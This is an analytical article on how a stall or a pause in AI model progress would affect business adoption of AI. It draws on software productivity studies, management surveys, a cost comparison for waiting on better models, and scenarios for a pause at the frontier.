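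Old systems slow down even companies with plenty of engineers. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The older code included a core dating from 2012. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

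Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, possibly because of faulty data or staff who do not understand the tools. He said firms rarely train people formally, so employees use AI as a "glorified Google" and their bosses conclude that AI isn't as good as they hoped. If each pilot costs $200,000 and a third succeed, a working system costs $600,000 on average, and a firm that would give up after two failures has a 44% chance of never getting one.

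Redesigning work around a system takes longer still. In a survey by McKinsey, which sells advice on such projects, nearly three-quarters of "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Only 92 respondents counted as high performers, meaning they said AI had brought significant value and contributed at least 5% of their profit before interest and tax. Firms that find AI useful also have more reason to redesign work around it, so the redesign may be partly a result of success.

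### Is management or capability the limit?

Narayanan argues that AI will spread slowly, even though he called it a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution in the July 2026 lecture. His research team studies what agents need besides capability before anyone can rely on them at work. He thinks the public misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's jobs.

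McKinsey's results fit this view. Models improved greatly between the summers of 2025 and 2026, yet the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to profit stayed at 37%, and the share of high performers at about 6%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. If better models were all that firms needed, some of the improvement in models should have shown up in profits, although a year may be too short.

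Others think that firms are slow because the systems still can't do enough of the work. In June, one company announced a public target and gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, but the announcement had little effect by itself. The share of pull requests written with AI rose most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues also found that gains grew with each generation of tools and that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. In Ramp's data, growth in Anthropic's business customers accelerated sharply in early 2026. In all these cases, firms or developers responded quickly once a better tool arrived.

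The National also cites a METR trial to argue that the bottleneck is increasingly organisational. In the trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on familiar open-source projects when they could use early-2025 AI tools. But they were doing individual tasks, without company approvals or old payment systems in the way, so the result is better evidence that the tools were not good enough for that work.

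The software studies suggest that both sides are partly right. Better models let developers produce more code, but people and procedures determined how much of it reached users. A stall would end the gains from better models, while people and procedures could keep improving. How far those improvements could go is uncertain, because He and colleagues could not separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of better models. When they tested their method by pretending that a model had come out in August 2025, a month with no release, the imaginary model appeared to help as much as the real ones.

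### Sending engineers to the customer

AI companies have begun to do some of the work of adapting AI to other firms themselves. Rajan reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture called Ode, which places Anthropic engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. He links this to the enormous cost of training, which puts AI companies under pressure to show revenue soon. He expects that if a few banks get much better chatbots this way, other banks will have to follow.

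An engineer placed inside a bank can see which records are missing, write tests from past cases and adjust the harness when the agent fails. The bank's own staff may never have done much of this work. Placing engineers with customers is also expensive and slow to scale up. Suppose a company has 1,000 such engineers, working in teams of five for six months at each customer. They could serve 400 customers a year, while the Census Bureau's sample alone includes 1.2 million businesses. Those 400 could still account for a good deal of office work if they were very large employers, and the teams could turn what they learned into products for smaller firms.

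AI companies would have even more reason to do this during a stall, because they could no longer attract customers with a better model. Some researchers who now invent training methods could work on customers' problems instead.

### When is it worth waiting for a better model?

A firm that expects a much better system soon has a reason to delay. Suppose that installing an agent costs $1 million and saves $600,000 a year, and that a firm switching to a later model has to pay the whole $1 million again. If it installs now, it gains the savings in the meantime but pays for installation twice. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the better model is due within

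cost of installing again ÷ yearly saving = 1,000,000 ÷ 600,000,

or about 20 months. If AI stops improving, the better model never arrives and waiting only loses money.

But a firm can often keep much of the first installation, such as cleaned-up records, connections to other software and rules about who approves what. If switching models costs just $300,000, waiting makes sense only when the better model is due within six months. So fear of obsolescence should delay projects that depend on one model's quirks much more than those that mostly prepare the firm. Overall, a stall could have a fairly modest effect on how much firms wait.

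Stable tools would also let staff build up experience without having to relearn them, and let managers write procedures that last. He and colleagues found that developers' output kept growing for at least nine months after they began using AI. During the study, the company switched coding tools from Cursor to Claude Code, and Anthropic released three major models.

Spare computing power could also ease a cost constraint that some firms already face. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including the price of tokens, had constrained their use of AI. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Chips that AI developers no longer needed for training could serve such customers, as long as companies kept them running.

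### Less money and less confidence

Investors might respond to a stall very differently from customers, since they fund data centres partly because they expect much better models. The National notes that the AI companies' prospects are closely tied to the American stock market. It argues that a slowdown would not stall the AI economy because businesses would have time to extract value from the AI they already have. Businesses could eventually do that, but investors could lose patience first. McKinsey found that 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year, and many of those plans may also depend on the hope of better systems.

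Some AI companies might then fail. Their models could remain available, because another company could buy the weights and keep running the models, and anyone can already run open-weight models. A customer could still lose support, security updates and the engineers who understood its installation. Many firms would probably choose suppliers more cautiously after seeing this happen to others.

A stall could also confirm the doubts of managers whose pilots had failed. Those who now try again with each new model would have no obvious time to retry. Smaller organisations seem most at risk, since their use of agents did not grow over the past year even though models improved quickly.

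The effects would therefore probably differ between firms. Large firms that already run working systems would gain most from stable tools and would have little reason to stop. Firms that had not started might take longer to adopt AI, unless a supplier offered them a finished product. A financial crash among AI companies would slow both groups and could easily outweigh the benefit of no longer waiting for better models.

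### Pausing the frontier or stopping everywhere

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He proposed slowing improvement enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up. Business commentators soon applied his safety argument to adoption. The National argued that most companies were "nowhere close to exhausting" the AI they already had, and that even a dramatic pause would leave them with a huge backlog of useful projects in customer service, finance, procurement and other areas.

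Low use is weak evidence for a backlog of that size. Firms might use AI for only 5.7% of working hours because they haven't yet tried it on the rest, or because the systems can't yet do much of that work reliably. The best evidence for a backlog comes from software, where the company in He and colleagues' study got large gains over ten months from tools that other companies could also buy. There is less evidence of a comparable backlog in procurement or finance.

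A pause at the frontier also differs from a stall everywhere. In a pause, the leading developers stop or slow work on their most capable models for a time. Most firms do not use those models to the full, and other developers could keep improving theirs. Rajan notes that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the best American ones, and that the American companies keep overtaking each other. Ordinary customers might therefore keep getting better and cheaper products for a while, even if the best model stayed the same.

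| | Pause by the leading developers | Frozen methods everywhere | Frozen models everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model available | Stays the same, or improves if developers release models they have held back | Improves through training on new tasks | Stays the same |
| Other developers | Can catch up | Can catch up with known methods | Stay behind |
| Reason for a firm to wait | Strong if the pause looks likely to end soon | Moderate | Weak |

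The effect of a pause depends on how long firms expect it to last. In the earlier example, a firm that has to install everything twice should wait for a better model due in a year, but not for one that a pause has pushed back to two years. But a pause of a few months might lead firms to put off projects until it ended.

The effect on adoption also depends on what governments or companies decide to slow. A pause on training new models could slow progress at the frontier, but it would also free chips for customers, which would tend to make existing AI cheaper to use. Rajan discusses American politicians' demands for a pause on approving new data centres. He expects this to make computing scarcer, so investors would have to limit how much of it goes to developing models and firms would pay more to use AI. Higher prices would weaken the case for replacing employees, which he regards as an advantage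 because firms would have time to redesign jobs around the people who hold them.
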